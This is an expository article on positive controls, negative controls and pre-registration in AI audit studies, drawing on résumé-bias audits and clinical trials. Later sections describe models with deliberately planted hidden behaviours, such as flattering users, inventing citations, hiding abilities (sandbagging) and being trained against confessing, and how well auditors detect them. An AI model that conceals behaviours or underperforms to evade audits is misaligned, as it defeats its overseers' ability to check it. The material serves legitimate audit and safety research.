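# Positive controls and pre-registration in audit studies of AI systems

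## Audit studies of AI systems and why finding nothing is ambiguous

An audit study gives an AI system chosen inputs and compares its outputs to learn whether it shows a specified behaviour, such as bias against a group of people, prior exposure to the questions on a test (test contamination), or a hidden objective. The effect the auditor is looking for is called the target effect, and nobody knows at the outset whether it is there. A null result means that the audit detected no effect, but it does not show that there is none. The system may not have the behaviour, or the study may have been unable to detect it.

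Two tools help tell these cases apart. A positive control is a case with a known effect that the auditor puts through the same procedure to show that the procedure can detect the effect. Pre-registration is a dated, unalterable record of the hypotheses, methods and planned analysis that the auditor makes before seeing any results.

### From employers to language models

Audit studies were used to test for discrimination by people before they were used on AI systems. In a correspondence test, researchers send employers pairs of fictitious applications that match in everything except one cue, usually the applicant's name, and count the callbacks. The best-known example is a 2004 study by the economists Bertrand and Mullainathan. According to Cen and Alur's *AI Auditing and the Access Question*, it found that résumés with White-sounding names received 50 percent more callbacks on average than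 identical résumés with African-American-sounding names.

A language model is in some ways easier to audit than an employer. Cen and Alur point out that auditing a firm's recruiters directly would mean gathering everyone involved in hiring, giving them a stack of applications and hoping they behave as usual. With a model, the auditor only needs to send inputs and record outputs, so studies can be large. *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (2026) built four pairs of fictitious profiles for each of 6,006 real job postings, which gave 24,024 comparisons between a Black and a White candidate. *Quantifying Gender Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) gave models the same résumé under different names and asked them direct questions, such as how qualified the candidate is.

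The results in this literature conflict. *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* (2026) reviews some of them. One audit reported advice that disadvantaged women and racial minorities, while another, with 750,000 prompts, reported hiring and salary recommendations that favoured White female-sounding names. In a preregistered replication by Vohra and Ravikiran across hiring, lending and medical triage, none of 36 planned contrasts remained significant after correction for multiple comparisons. The choice between asking for ratings and asking for rankings also had effects comparable to the demographic ones in that replication.

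The 36 null results may mean that names have little effect on these models in these tasks, or that the instrument could not detect the effect. The number of null results helps less than it seems to in deciding between these explanations, because a fault common to all the comparisons would hide any effect in all of them.

The second possibility matters more where an audit has legal weight. Cen and Alur propose treating the null hypothesis as a legal presumption, with the burden of proof on whoever wants to overturn it. Under that rule, an audit that can't detect anything leaves the presumption in place, and the developer appears to have been cleared.

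### One audit, link by link

In a hypothetical audit, an auditor has 200 résumés for nursing jobs and writes two versions of each, identical except that one has a White-sounding name and the other a Black-sounding name. She asks a language model to rate every candidate from 1 to 10 and compares the two groups' average ratings. Suppose the model really does rate the candidates with Black-sounding names half a point lower. That difference will appear in her results only if she does five steps correctly: changing the input, querying the model, parsing the answer, computing a score and comparing the groups.

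The first link breaks if her template puts the name in a header and a privacy filter strips headers before the résumé reaches the model. The model then receives the same résumé twice. The link can also break more subtly, when the name reaches the model but doesn't signal race because the auditor picked names that people of any background might have.

An audit can find no difference between two versions of a résumé even when the model would treat them differently. Software often stores answers and reuses them to save money. If it identifies requests by résumé number, the second version of each résumé gets the stored answer to the first. Asking for a score can also hide a difference. If all 200 résumés are excellent, the model may give every one a 9.

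Parsing means extracting the rating from the model's prose. A model might write that on a scale of 1 to 10 the candidate is a 7, and a program that takes the first number will record a 1. It will record a 1 for every candidate, so the two groups will match perfectly. Recording a 5 for every unreadable answer causes a milder form of the same problem, since each 5 pulls the two averages closer together.

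Even a correctly parsed answer can yield the wrong score. *Bias in the Tails* (2026) examines nearly a million summaries that language models wrote from 1,073 synthetic résumés, with the names systematically varied. It separates each summary's factual content from its evaluative framing and traces the name-conditioned bias mainly to the framing. An auditor who scored only factual accuracy would probably have missed most of the bias.

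An audit can also miss a real difference because the comparison mixes up its groups. Schumi and Wittes (2011), in *Through the looking glass*, describe a drug trial with randomisation so flawed that each group has half its patients on the new drug and half on the old. The groups look alike whatever the drugs do. In the résumé audit, sorting one column of a spreadsheet without the others has the same effect. If a fraction *m* of the labels in each group is wrong, the expected difference is multiplied by 1 − 2*m*, so it halves when a quarter of the labels are wrong and disappears when half are.

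Most real faults are partial, and their effects multiply. If the name reaches the model in 80% of queries, the program reads 90% of the answers (and records a 5 for the rest), and 10% of the labels in each group are wrong, which shrinks the difference by another 20%, then the measured difference falls from half a point to 0.5 × 0.8 × 0.9 × 0.8, or about 0.29. The sample size needed to detect a difference is inversely proportional to the square of that difference, so with the same noise the auditor would need about three times as many résumés as she planned. All three faults can occur without an error message.

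A fault can also create a false difference, for instance if the program fails more often on answers about one group than on answers about the other. But faults that affect both versions equally push the measured difference towards zero, and such faults can arise by accident in many ways.

### Four safeguards in the same example

The auditor's positive control could be a second set of pairs in which one version of each résumé lacks the nursing licence that the job requires. She has good reason to expect the model to rate the unlicensed candidate lower, and she can confirm this beforehand by reading some of its answers herself. If her procedure detects no difference in these pairs either, its failure to detect a difference between names is no evidence that the model treats the names equally.

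A negative control is a case with no effect. The auditor puts it through the same procedure to learn how often the procedure reports an effect that isn't there. Here she pairs each résumé with an exact copy, including the name. Models usually generate answers with some randomness, so individual ratings will differ a little. If her test is set to allow false positives 5% of the time but finds a "significant" gap between the copies in 20% of repeated runs, she should not trust a gap it finds between names.

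A manipulation check tests whether the intended change to the input or the model took place. In an audit that varies a name in the input, the auditor can save the exact text the model received and search it for the name. She might also ask the model separately what background the name suggests, to check that it matches the one she intended.

Pre-registration fixes in advance how she will interpret the results. Before the first query, she records that she will compare average ratings and that the licence control must show a gap of at least one point. She also records that if it does not, she will report the result on names as inconclusive, meaning that it is evidence neither for nor against the effect. Without this record, she could see the control fail, decide afterwards that licences were never a fair test, and publish the null result anyway. The record also limits her freedom to try one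 analysis after another until one shows an effect.

None of the four can replace another. If the privacy filter strips the résumé's header, which contains the name, but leaves the body, which contains the licence, the positive control passes even though the name never reaches the system. Only the manipulation check detects this fault. If the program records a 1 for everyone, the manipulation check passes because the saved text contains every name, and the fault shows up only in the positive control, where the licence has no effect.

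### How clinical trials handle the same problem

Drug regulators faced this ambiguity long before anyone audited a language model. When an effective treatment exists, giving patients a placebo can be unethical, so researchers often test a new drug against the established one and try to show that it is about as good. If the two drugs have similar results, both may have worked, or neither may have worked in that trial.

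*E 10 Choice of Control Group and Related Issues in Clinical Trials* (2001), the US Food and Drug Administration's edition of an international guideline, defines assay sensitivity as a trial's ability to distinguish an effective treatment from a less effective or ineffective one. Applied to audits, the term means a particular study's ability to detect an effect of the relevant size if one exists.

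An effective drug can show no effect in a particular trial. Pater (2004), in *Equivalence and noninferiority trials*, gives the example of ondansetron, an anti-nausea drug that is known to work but showed no effect in many placebo-controlled trials. The share of patients with nausea and vomiting in those trials ranged from 10% to 96%. If few patients in a trial would have been sick without treatment, even an excellent drug can prevent only a few cases.

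Researchers can still argue indirectly that a trial without a placebo group was sensitive. The FDA guidance calls for evidence that similar past trials regularly distinguished effective treatments from ineffective ones, and assurance that nothing in the conduct of the present trial undermined that ability. One problem it lists is patients not taking their tablets, which resembles an audit in which the names on the résumés never reached the model. Another is patients who would have recovered anyway, which leaves no room for the drug to help, just as there is no room for a name to raise a score when the 200 excellent nurses all get a 9.

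The direct solution is a third arm. Patients receive the new drug, the established drug or a placebo, all within one trial. If the established drug beats the placebo, the trial has shown that it can detect a working drug, and a failure of the new drug to beat the placebo then counts against the new drug. If the established drug does not beat the placebo either, the fault may lie with the trial. Tang, Yu and Tang (2014), in *Testing non-inferiority of a new treatment in three-arm clinical trials*, put the full requirement for a successful new drug into one line:

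π_P < π_R − Δ < π_T

The three π's are the response rates on placebo, the established (reference) drug and the new (test) drug, and Δ is the largest loss of benefit the researchers will accept. If 30% of patients respond to placebo and 50% to the established drug, and Δ is 10 percentage points, the new drug needs a response rate above 40%. Researchers cannot check the left-hand inequality from a two-arm trial's own data.

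A trial of St John's wort (*Hypericum perforatum*) shows what happens when that inequality fails. *Effect of Hypericum perforatum (St John's wort) in major depressive disorder* (2002) reports how the Hypericum Depression Trial Study Group randomly assigned 340 outpatients with major depression to the herb, a placebo or sertraline, an established antidepressant. After eight weeks, 23.9% of the patients on the herb had responded fully, compared with 31.9% on placebo and 24.8% on sertraline. Sertraline did not differ significantly from placebo on either primary measure, though it did beat placebo on one secondary measure, so the trial had some sensitivity. The researchers acknowledged that low assay sensitivity might explain the result, but noted that the herb had shown no trend towards efficacy. According to a summary on the medical website HealthPlexus, without the sertraline arm readers would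 have taken the result as evidence against the herb and never considered the trial's sensitivity.

An audit that finds no bias most closely resembles another case in the FDA guidance, a trial meant to show that a drug does *not* have some side effect. Similar rates of the side effect on drug and placebo are reassuring only if the trial would have detected the side effect if the drug caused it. The guidance therefore says that such a trial should ordinarily include a treatment known to cause the side effect. In the résumé audit, the rating gap corresponds to the side effect, and the missing licence is the positive control, corresponding to the treatment known to cause it.

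Medical researchers did not always reason this carefully. In *Claims of equivalence in medical research*, Greene and colleagues (2000) reviewed 88 papers, published between 1992 and 1996, that claimed two treatments were equivalent. According to Pater, 67% of the papers declared equivalence after a test failed to detect a difference. Only 23% used an equivalence test, which involves setting a boundary for how large a difference would matter and testing whether the difference lies inside it. The remaining 10% offered no statistical evaluation. A quarter of the reports had 20 patients or fewer per group. With 20 per group, a standard test would detect the difference between a 50% and a 70% response rate only about one time in four, so it would probably miss even a considerable difference between treatments.

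Sloppiness usually hurts researchers who are trying to show a difference, because it hides the difference. But trials that aim to show no important loss of benefit "tend to reward the careless", Schumi and Wittes write. A company that audits its own model and hopes for a clean result has much the same incentive problem, because nearly every bug in the audit makes that result more likely.

### How far a null result should move a reader

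To quantify this ambiguity, suppose that before the audit the target effect has a 50% chance of being real. If the procedure works, it has a 90% chance of detecting an effect of the stated size when one exists (its power). If the procedure is broken, or if there is no effect, it reports a positive result 5% of the time by chance. Let *w* be the probability that the procedure works.

A null result can arise while the effect is real in two ways. Either the procedure works and misses the effect, with probability 0.1*w*, or the procedure is broken and stays silent, with probability 0.95(1 − *w*). If there is no effect, a null result has probability 0.95 either way. Bayes' rule then gives, since the even prior cancels:

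P(effect | null) = [0.1*w* + 0.95(1 − *w*)] / [0.1*w* + 0.95(1 − *w*) + 0.95]

For *w* = 0.8 the numerator is 0.08 + 0.19 = 0.27, and 0.27 / 1.22 is about 22%. The same method gives the chance of the effect after a positive result.

| Chance that the procedure works | Chance of the effect after a null result | Chance of the effect after a positive result |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 9.5% | 95% |
| 80% | 22% | 94% |
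| 50% | 36% | 90% |
| 0% | 50% | 50% |

Doubt about whether the procedure works weakens a null result much more than a positive one. If a reader goes from being certain that the procedure works to giving it a 50% chance, the probability that a positive result reflects a real effect falls only from 95% to 90%, while the probability that a null result has missed a real effect rises from 9.5% to 36%. An auditor can therefore be fairly relaxed about an untested procedure when it finds something, but should not be when it finds nothing. This assumes that a broken procedure produces false positives no more often than a working one, which a negative control can check.

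Low statistical power also makes a null result ambiguous. If a procedure certainly works but has only 50% power, a null result still leaves a 34% chance that the effect exists. This is about as bad as using a procedure with 90% power that has a 50% chance of being broken.

The weak point of the calculation is *w*, the probability that the procedure works, because nobody has measured it. One reader trusts the auditor's code and puts *w* at 80%. Another has written such code and puts it at 50%. After the same null result, they put the chance of a real effect at 22% and 36%. The auditor could then add a positive control that is about as hard to detect as the target effect, so that it passes 90% of the time if the procedure works and 5% of the time if it is broken. If the control passes, the first reader's confidence in the procedure rises from 80% to nearly 99% and the second's from 50% to 95%.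 After the null result on names, they now put the chance of a real effect at 10.5% and 13%, so most of their disagreement is gone. If the control fails, even the first reader puts that chance at 42%, not far below the 50% at which everyone started.

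## Choosing a known effect to reproduce

The missing nursing licence is a convenient positive control because almost everyone would agree that a hospital should prefer the licensed nurse. Other audits have no control this obvious. An auditor looking for a hidden objective doesn't know which prompt would reveal it, so she can't just edit a prompt and expect the answer to change. She has to find a known effect elsewhere, and her choice determines which faults the control can catch.

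### Four kinds of control

An auditor can repeat a published effect on the model that showed it, alter the input in a way that should change the answer, train a behaviour into a model, or add an effect to recorded outputs.

Suppose an earlier study found that one version of a model gave lower ratings to candidates with a two-year gap in employment. The auditor can repeat that comparison on the same version with her own template, parser and analysis. If she finds the difference too, all five links worked for that comparison. If she doesn't, her procedure may be at fault, the original finding may have been a fluke, or the developer may have changed the model without changing its name. Published results on names conflict so much that it is hard to say which would count as known. Luo, Liang and Xuan (2026) report in *SteerCheck* that, in a preliminary study, the results they had registered as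 anchors for one model did not reproduce on new data. They withdrew a claim that depended on those results.

Changing the input, for example by removing the licence, has the advantage of testing the same model that is under audit. This control covers querying, parsing, scoring and comparing. It covers the editing of the input only if the edit takes the same route as the audited change, which is why the licence control could pass while a privacy filter was removing every name. The auditor can fix this by putting the licence in the header, as the letters "RN" after the name. A filter that strips the header then removes the licence too, and the control correctly fails.

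When a behaviour has no agreed trigger, the auditor can train a copy of the model to have it and run the whole audit on the copy. *CleanScore* (2026), for instance, contaminates a model with test items and then runs its contamination audit on that model. Unlike an input change, a planted behaviour can test whether the auditor's questions would bring out a behaviour when she doesn't know what triggers it. The drawback is that she learns about the copy rather than the original model, and the training may have changed more than she intended.

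The easiest option is to add a known effect to recorded outputs. The auditor subtracts half a point from every rating of a candidate with a Black-sounding name and checks that the gap her analysis reports shifts by half a point. She can repeat this thousands of times, with effects of any size, without sending another query. But this tests only the analysis. If the parser had recorded a 1 for every candidate, subtracting half a point would still produce a half-point gap, and the control would pass even though the recorded ratings were useless.

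Checks of the analysis are still worth running, because analyses fail too. Luo and colleagues tried a detection rule on 24 cases, 18 with a grafted effect and 6 without, and it caught only 6 of the 18. A revised rule caught all 18 with no false alarms on the other 6, but they tested it on the same cases that had revealed the first rule's failures, so the perfect score probably overstates its accuracy.

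| Control | Changing the input | Querying the model | Parsing | Scoring and comparing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Published effect, repeated | Yes, for the published change | Yes, on the model that showed the effect | Yes | Yes |
| Input change | Only if it takes the same route as the audit's own change | Yes, on the audited model | Yes | Yes |
| Planted behaviour | Yes, if the audit's own inputs trigger it | Yes, but on an altered model | Yes | Yes |
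| Effect added to recorded outputs | No | No | No | Yes |

### Matching the control to the target effect

Whichever kind of control she picks, the auditor should run it with the same template, model settings, parser, analysis and detection threshold as the audit. If she uses a more polished prompt for the control, or four times as many résumés, she has tested a better procedure than the one that produced her null result.

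The control effect should also be about as large as the target effect, because a much larger one can pass even when the audit is too insensitive to be of much use. Suppose the missing licence costs a candidate five points out of ten, the auditor is looking for a half-point gap between names, and faults in her software shrink every difference by three-quarters. The licence gap falls to 1.25 points, which is still above the one-point threshold she set, so the control passes. But the name gap falls to an eighth of a point, and she would need 16 times as many résumés to detect it.

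One year less of experience might be a better control, if it lowers a candidate's rating by about half a point. But the researcher needs an independent reason to believe that figure. If she estimates it with the same software, the software's faults will shrink her estimate too, so she should read a sample of the answers herself. She should also judge the size of the effect relative to the noise, because a half-point gap is much easier to see when ratings barely vary between résumés.

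Where possible, the researcher should test several strengths of the known effect, say one, three and five years less experience. The smallest difference she can reliably detect gives her a rough idea of how small a name effect her null result could rule out. The measured gap should also grow with the difference in experience, which a gap caused by chance or a software bug usually won't do.

Planted behaviours allow something similar. Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026), in *How to train your model organism*, blend a model trained to have a behaviour with the original it came from ("model organism" is the field's name for a model with a planted behaviour). Each weight in the blend is

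W = (1 − q) × W_original + q × W_trained

with q between 0 and 1. At q = 0 the auditor has the original model, and at q = 1 the fully trained one. Wang and colleagues use the method to limit the damage that training does, but an auditor could use the same formula to make a series of models with weaker and weaker versions of a behaviour, and see at which point her audit stops noticing.

### Facts and style in consumer complaints

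In *Same Facts, Different Remedy*, Priest (2026) audited how AI systems handle complaints about banks, using an input change as a control. He took real complaints from a US government database and told language models to rewrite each one in 36 styles while keeping every fact. The styles combined two ages, three kinds of place, two levels of education and three socioeconomic levels. Three systems then chose between no action, non-monetary action and a monetary remedy, scored as tiers 0, 1 and 2. GPT-4o-mini and GPT-5-mini return a single answer, while Jev returns a probability for each remedy.

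On 1,000 complaints that Priest had held back for the final test, older, college-educated and higher-status styles received slightly more generous treatment, but every gap in the rate of monetary remedies was within 0.5 percentage points. One possible explanation was that the systems barely used the text of the complaints.

To test this, Priest had GPT-4o-mini write three edited versions of each of 200 complaints, leaving the wording and tone alone. One added a documented bank error with a dollar loss, one recast the problem as the customer's own mistake or as terms the customer had agreed to, and one multiplied every dollar amount by ten. Adding the bank error raised the outcome by 1.17 tiers for GPT-4o-mini, 0.89 for GPT-5-mini and 0.76 for Jev. Blaming the customer lowered it by 0.3 to 0.4 tiers. The difference in outcome between these two versions was 49 times the largest style gap for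 GPT-4o-mini, 387 times for GPT-5-mini and 75 times for Jev. The registered pass mark was 5 times.

These figures rule out the worrying explanation, because they show that the systems read the complaints and that Priest's software recorded their decisions well enough to pick up a change in the facts. But they are very weak evidence that the study could detect small effects. With equal noise, detecting an effect 49 times smaller takes about 2,400 times as many complaints.

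The ratio is also a strange way to score a control, because the control looks better when style matters less in the results. GPT-5-mini reacted less to the facts than GPT-4o-mini did, yet its ratio is eight times as high because its largest style gap was only about 0.003 tiers, compared with 0.03 for GPT-4o-mini. If the rewriting had failed and all 36 versions had come out identical, the style gap would have been close to zero and the ratio enormous. A fault that halved every effect would have left the ratio unchanged. A fixed threshold in tiers would have avoided both problems.

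Priest also registered the controls about nine hours after recording the main results, so he knew the size of the style gaps when he set the threshold at 5. For GPT-4o-mini, the two opposite fact edits had to end up at least 0.16 tiers apart on a scale from 0 to 2, and it would have been very surprising if they had not.

The main results are better evidence that this study could detect small effects, because it detected some. On the rewrites that GPT-4o-mini had written, Jev treated college-educated styles more generously than high-school styles by 0.006 tiers (95% confidence interval 0.003 to 0.009). This shows that the study could detect a small education effect. It is weaker evidence for geography, where Priest detected no effect, because the fact edits cannot show whether the rewrites sounded rural or urban. The size of the effect seems to depend a lot on how recognisable the style is.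 GPT-4o-mini's own education gap was 0.032 tiers overall, but 0.053 where Jev could recognise the intended level of education and 0.009, with an interval that included zero, where the style was ambiguous.

The same study shows that passing a control with blatant changes doesn't prove a checker can reliably detect subtle ones. Priest used two other language models to check whether the style rewrites had altered any facts that could affect the remedy. He tested the checkers on his deliberate fact edits, and they flagged 99% and 98% of them, well above the 80% he required. On the style rewrites, where any changes were subtle, one checker flagged 3.3% and the other 11.7%. Their agreement, measured by Cohen's kappa, was 0.16, where 0 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect, so at least one of them was unreliable on subtle changes.

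A weaker edit would have been a more demanding control. Multiplying the dollar amounts by ten raised the rate of monetary remedies by 6 to 12 percentage points in the two GPT models, whereas the rates under the other two edits differed by 91.5 points for GPT-4o-mini. Priest treated the tenfold edit as exploratory, and even a 6-point effect is more than ten times the largest style gap, but it is closer to the effect size that mattered.

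The edits also changed more than the facts. According to Jev's scores, blaming the customer made the complaint sound less confident and less coherent, and adding a bank error improved its argument. Some of the apparent response to the facts may therefore have been a response to presentation. The response was large enough that this probably doesn't change the conclusion, but with a weaker control it could.

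Strong controls do suit this study's test for a large loss of information. Priest tried rewriting every complaint into one plain style before the decision, and GPT-4o-mini's education and status gaps fell by 94% and 87%. The rewriting might have blurred the facts along with the style, so he also applied it to the fact edits. The model's response to them stayed at 99% of its earlier size.

### A control for steering vectors

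In the main study of *SteerCheck*, Luo and colleagues test whether the effect of activation steering is specific to the concept it targets. Activation steering changes a model's behaviour while it runs by adding a vector (a long list of numbers) to its internal activations. To make a vector against sycophancy, the tendency to agree with users even when they are wrong, researchers record the model's activations on pairs of contrasting answers and average the differences. Adding this vector may well change the model's behaviour, but so might adding any other vector of similar size.

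They compare the vector with three families of alternatives: random directions, random directions within the eight dominant dimensions of the model's activations, and vectors rebuilt from the same pairs after randomly swapping which answer counts as positive. They scale every vector to disturb the model's output on unrelated prompts by about the same amount. To pass, the original vector must beat all three families at a strict significance threshold, both in its average effect and in its effect on the items near the bottom of the distribution.

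The sycophancy vector did not pass in Qwen3-14B, the model in the main audit. Its average effect beat the first two families but not the rebuilt vectors, and its effect on the lowest items beat none of the three. A reader could reasonably ask whether any vector would pass such a test.

Luo and colleagues ran a language control, a vector that makes the model continue English text in French. They also ran a detox comparator, a vector meant to reduce toxic language, and predicted that it would do less well than the language vector. They tested both vectors in two models.

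| Model | Vector | Margin | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | Language | 39.70 | Pass |
| Qwen3-14B | Detox | −0.94 | No pass |
| DeepSeek-V2-Lite | Language | 2.81 | Pass |
| DeepSeek-V2-Lite | Detox | 0.88 | Pass |

So the test can be passed, and the language vector did better than the detox vector in both models, as predicted. But the detox vector also passed in one of the two models, so the test doesn't separate the two kinds of vector.

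The researchers ran these controls after the audit, although their paper presents them first, on the grounds that "a negative audit is uninterpretable until the gate is shown to be passable". They disclose this order, and they fixed the controls' design before seeing the controls' results. A late control can still be informative if the procedure hasn't changed in the meantime, but here the controls passed a larger and somewhat different version of the test that the sycophancy vector had failed. They used 512 test items where the audit used 128, 999 vectors in each comparison family where the audit used 320, and a different method of swapping the pairs. The language vectors also acted on different layers of the models than the sycophancy vector did.

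The three passes are also fragile. The rebuilt vectors are a fair comparison only if, without a real effect, either answer in a pair was equally likely to count as the positive one. Luo and colleagues checked how much the results depend on such assumptions with a sensitivity parameter, Γ, and none of the passes held when Γ was set at 1.10. In analyses of this kind, Γ usually limits how far the odds may stray from even, so 1.10 would allow only probabilities between about 48% and 52%.

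The same paper includes a control at seven strengths, which is more useful than the language vector for interpreting the failed audit. The researchers built vectors with known alignments, from 0.02 to 0.20, to the direction in which the behaviour changes fastest. They counted a strength as detected if at least three-quarters of the vectors at that strength exceeded the 95th percentile of all three families. Only the strongest, 0.20, met this condition. The real sycophancy vector had an alignment of 0.154, close to the 0.15 strength that the test missed. The main audit used a stricter threshold, so a vector of this strength would probably fail on the average effect whether or not it is specific. The control did not calibrate the part of the test that uses the lowest items.

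Much of the difficulty comes from the rebuilt vectors. About a quarter had a cosine above 0.5 with the original (1 would mean the same direction), and the four that beat it all had cosines above 0.80, so the original in effect had to outperform near-copies of itself. Against purely random directions, an alignment of about 0.07 would have been enough.

In the same series, a tenfold increase in alignment, from 0.02 to 0.20, raised the effect only 2.5 times. The strength setting can therefore be a poor guide to the size of the effect, so an auditor who uses several strengths should match the control to the target by the effect she measures.

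### Models with planted behaviours

Auditors can now use a ready-made collection of controls for hidden behaviours. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) provides 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, an openly available language model, each with one of 14 planted behaviours, such as flattering users, inventing citations, or quietly favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions. The researchers planted each behaviour in two ways, by training the model on conversations that demonstrate it or on synthetic documents that describe it. They combined each method with weaker or stronger training against confessing the behaviour, which gives 14 × 2 × 2 = 56 models. The planting worked in all 56, which show their behaviour more strongly than the original Llama does.

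The auditor in this benchmark is an AI system built on Claude Haiku 4.5. It questions a model, sometimes with an extra tool, and then makes ten guesses about the hidden behaviour. It succeeds if any of the ten is right. Sheshadri and colleagues ran it 16 times for each combination of model and tool.

| Tool, in addition to ordinary chat | Success rate |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Many varied texts for the model to continue outside the chat format | 58.0% |
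| Many varied contexts in which the model writes the user's message | 53.2% |
| Many varied prompts with the start of the answer already filled in | 51.6% |
| Summaries of conversations held by Petri, another automated auditor | 30.9% |
| A steering vector meant to make the model more honest | 22.3% |

The training method mattered about as much as the tool. The auditor's average success rate across tools was 51.3% on models trained on documents with the weaker training against confessing, and 22.2% on models trained on conversations with the stronger training. Tools that read or alter the model's internal activations raised the success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on the easier group, but on models with the stronger training they did slightly worse on average than ordinary chat.

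If an auditor uses these models as her positive control, her choice among them can change how she reads a null result. In the calculation from the previous section, with an even prior and a 5% false positive rate, a null result from a procedure that detects 51.3% of planted behaviours leaves a 34% chance that the behaviour is there. If the procedure detects only 22.2%, the chance is 45%, so she has learned almost nothing. The best tool found 86.6% of behaviours in the easier group, and at that rate the chance falls to 12%. The 5% is an assumption, because *AuditBench* contains no models without a planted behaviour on which to count false positives. These could be common, since each run allows ten guesses.

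The type of behaviour matters too, because a control for one behaviour is weak evidence about another, even when the auditor runs exactly the same procedure. With Petri's summaries, the auditor identified a tendency to defer to mistaken users in 41 of 64 runs, up from 17 with chat alone, but it identified a strong concern for animal welfare in only 37 of 64, down from 60. A researcher who had validated the tool only on deference would have thought it a clear improvement.

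Wang and colleagues offer a closer match for a bias audit. They trained models to make three biased medical judgements: to diagnose rheumatoid arthritis when the patient is a woman, to recommend aggressive treatment when the patient is young, and to give low doses when the patient is Asian. For each bias, they built two sets of cases that differ only in whether the patient has the trait. The second set is needed because a model that had learned to diagnose arthritis in everybody would look perfectly biased if tested only on women. The results confirm that the planted bias depends on the trait only if the model makes the biased judgement often for patients with the trait and rarely for those without it.

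### Are planted behaviours too easy to find?

Critics of these controls worry that planted behaviours are easier to find than ones that arise in ordinary training. Training on a narrow topic does seem to leave traces in a model. In *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) compared models' activations before and after such training. According to Sheshadri and colleagues' summary, an AI system that examined the differences inferred the training topic significantly more accurately than methods that only prompted the model. If an audit finds a planted behaviour through such traces, it can pass its control and still miss a natural behaviour that left none.

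Sheshadri and colleagues accept that this may apply to their own models. They varied the training to reduce the problem. The drop from 51.3% to 22.2% suggests they were right to, since one training method can make an audit look more than twice as sensitive as another. But varying the planted models doesn't show how easily an audit would detect natural behaviours, and the researchers say they don't know which of their training methods comes closest to future models.

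Wang and colleagues' results complicate the objection, because they suggest that planting a behaviour can also make it harder to read. They re-examined two collections of models released by other researchers. In one, the models make yes-or-no decisions, such as whether to buy a car, by a hidden rule. These models had become worse at ordinary conversation, and another language model could often tell their written reasoning from the original model's. Wang and colleagues retrained 80 of them with a gentler method and tried to recover the hidden rules with several tools, including the logit lens, which translates a model's intermediate activations into words. The logit lens results tended to improve most on the models whose general knowledge and conversation had recovered most.

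The other collection comes from *The Model Organism Lottery* (2026), in which Szablewski and colleagues planted three harmless quirks, using up to seven training methods for each. Across 19 of these models, the success of the logit lens correlated with the model's general knowledge (0.76) and conversation quality (0.61). The more a model resembled the original, the easier its quirk was to read. These correlations come from small models and mainly from one technique, so they are weak evidence on their own. They do make it hard to claim that planting a quirk always helps the auditor, and they support the call in Arcadia Alignment's *Your Model Organisms Might Be Fried* for more natural planted models.

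Some planted behaviours are designed to be hard to find. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) reports that a team of auditors could not reliably tell harmless models from models trained to hide their abilities.

*Three types of model organism*, an online discussion, distinguishes planted models built as worst cases from those built to resemble the real thing. Worst-case models put an upper bound on how difficult a problem could be and needn't be realistic, while the lifelike ones needn't be difficult. An audit that finds a true worst case should also find easier natural behaviours, so the objection has little force against it, although it is hard to know that a case really is the worst.

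The objection that planted behaviours are easier to find weakens a pass much more than a failure, at least with an ordinary planted model. If the objection is right, an audit that misses a planted behaviour has failed an easy test, and its null result on the real target deserves little trust. A pass shows only that the audit can find behaviours of that kind and strength, planted in that way. The auditor can support a broader claim by repeating the control with several training methods and at lower strengths, and should report the lowest detection rate along with the average.

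## Setting the control's pass mark and the sample size

Once the auditor has chosen a known effect, she must decide how large a gap counts as reproducing it and how many queries to send. Suppose she is auditing a model that screens job applications. She has good evidence that adding a relevant certificate raises the recommendation rate from 50% to 60%, and she uses this ten-point rise as her positive control. Her target effect is a gap in that rate between applicants with different names, and she wants to detect one as small as three points.

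Three percentage points is a realistic target. *Biases in the Blind Spot* (2026), an audit of language models that used 766 to 2,500 pairs of inputs at its final stage, reports 52 biases. They average 3.4 percentage points and range from 1.5 to 6.0. For 17 of them, the 95% confidence interval includes zero, so a few may be chance findings.

### How many applications the audit needs

If the auditor puts different applications in the two arms (the groups she compares), the number she needs in each arm is approximately

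n = (z_α/2 + z_β)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two recommendation rates, α is the false positive rate she accepts, and 1 − β is the power she wants. The z's are cut-offs from the normal distribution, 1.960 for a two-sided 5% test and 1.282 for 90% power. *Impact of Sample Size and Its Estimation in Medical Research* (Gan, 2025) gives the general form for comparing two averages. For a yes-or-no outcome, the variance is p(1 − p).

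For the certificate, (1.960 + 1.282)² is 10.51 and the two variances add up to 0.49, so she needs 10.51 × 0.49 / 0.10², or about 515 applications per arm. For a rise from 50% to 53%, the same calculation gives about 5,830. *Statistical primer* (Hickey, Grant and colleagues, 2018) uses a slightly different version of the formula, which gives 518 for the certificate.

Suppose she plans only for the control and stops at 515 per arm. Her power to detect an effect at a fixed sample size is

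power = Φ(|p₁ − p₂| / SE − 1.960), where SE = √{[p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / n}

and Φ(x) is the share of a normal distribution that lies below x. For the three-point effect the standard error (SE) is 3.1 points, and the power is Φ(0.96 − 1.96), or about 16%. So the audit will detect the certificate nine times out of ten and miss a three-point name gap five times out of six. With an even prior and a 5% false positive rate, a null result on names would lower the chance of a three-point gap from 50% only to 47%. Passing the ten-point control makes almost no difference to this.

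Real audits have the same problem. *Plausible but Not Valid* (2026) tests language models as stand-ins for survey respondents, with 100 pairs of answers per comparison. Changing a simulated respondent's education had an effect of 0.59 standard deviations, and changing the gender had one of 0.12. After correction for multiple comparisons, the study had 80% power only for effects of 0.50 or more. Its power to detect the gender effect works out to about 22% without the correction and 0.2% with it. The paper sensibly treats the gender result only as a hint of the effect's direction.

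Having too few repeats is another common cause of low power. *The Dice Roll Method* (2026), a protocol for auditing which brands language models recommend, calculates the power of published studies that sent each query five times. For a single comparison, five repeats give 15% to 19% power with a common rank-based test, even when the effect is large. In another dataset it examines, reaching 80% power for a large effect takes 15 to 25 repeats.

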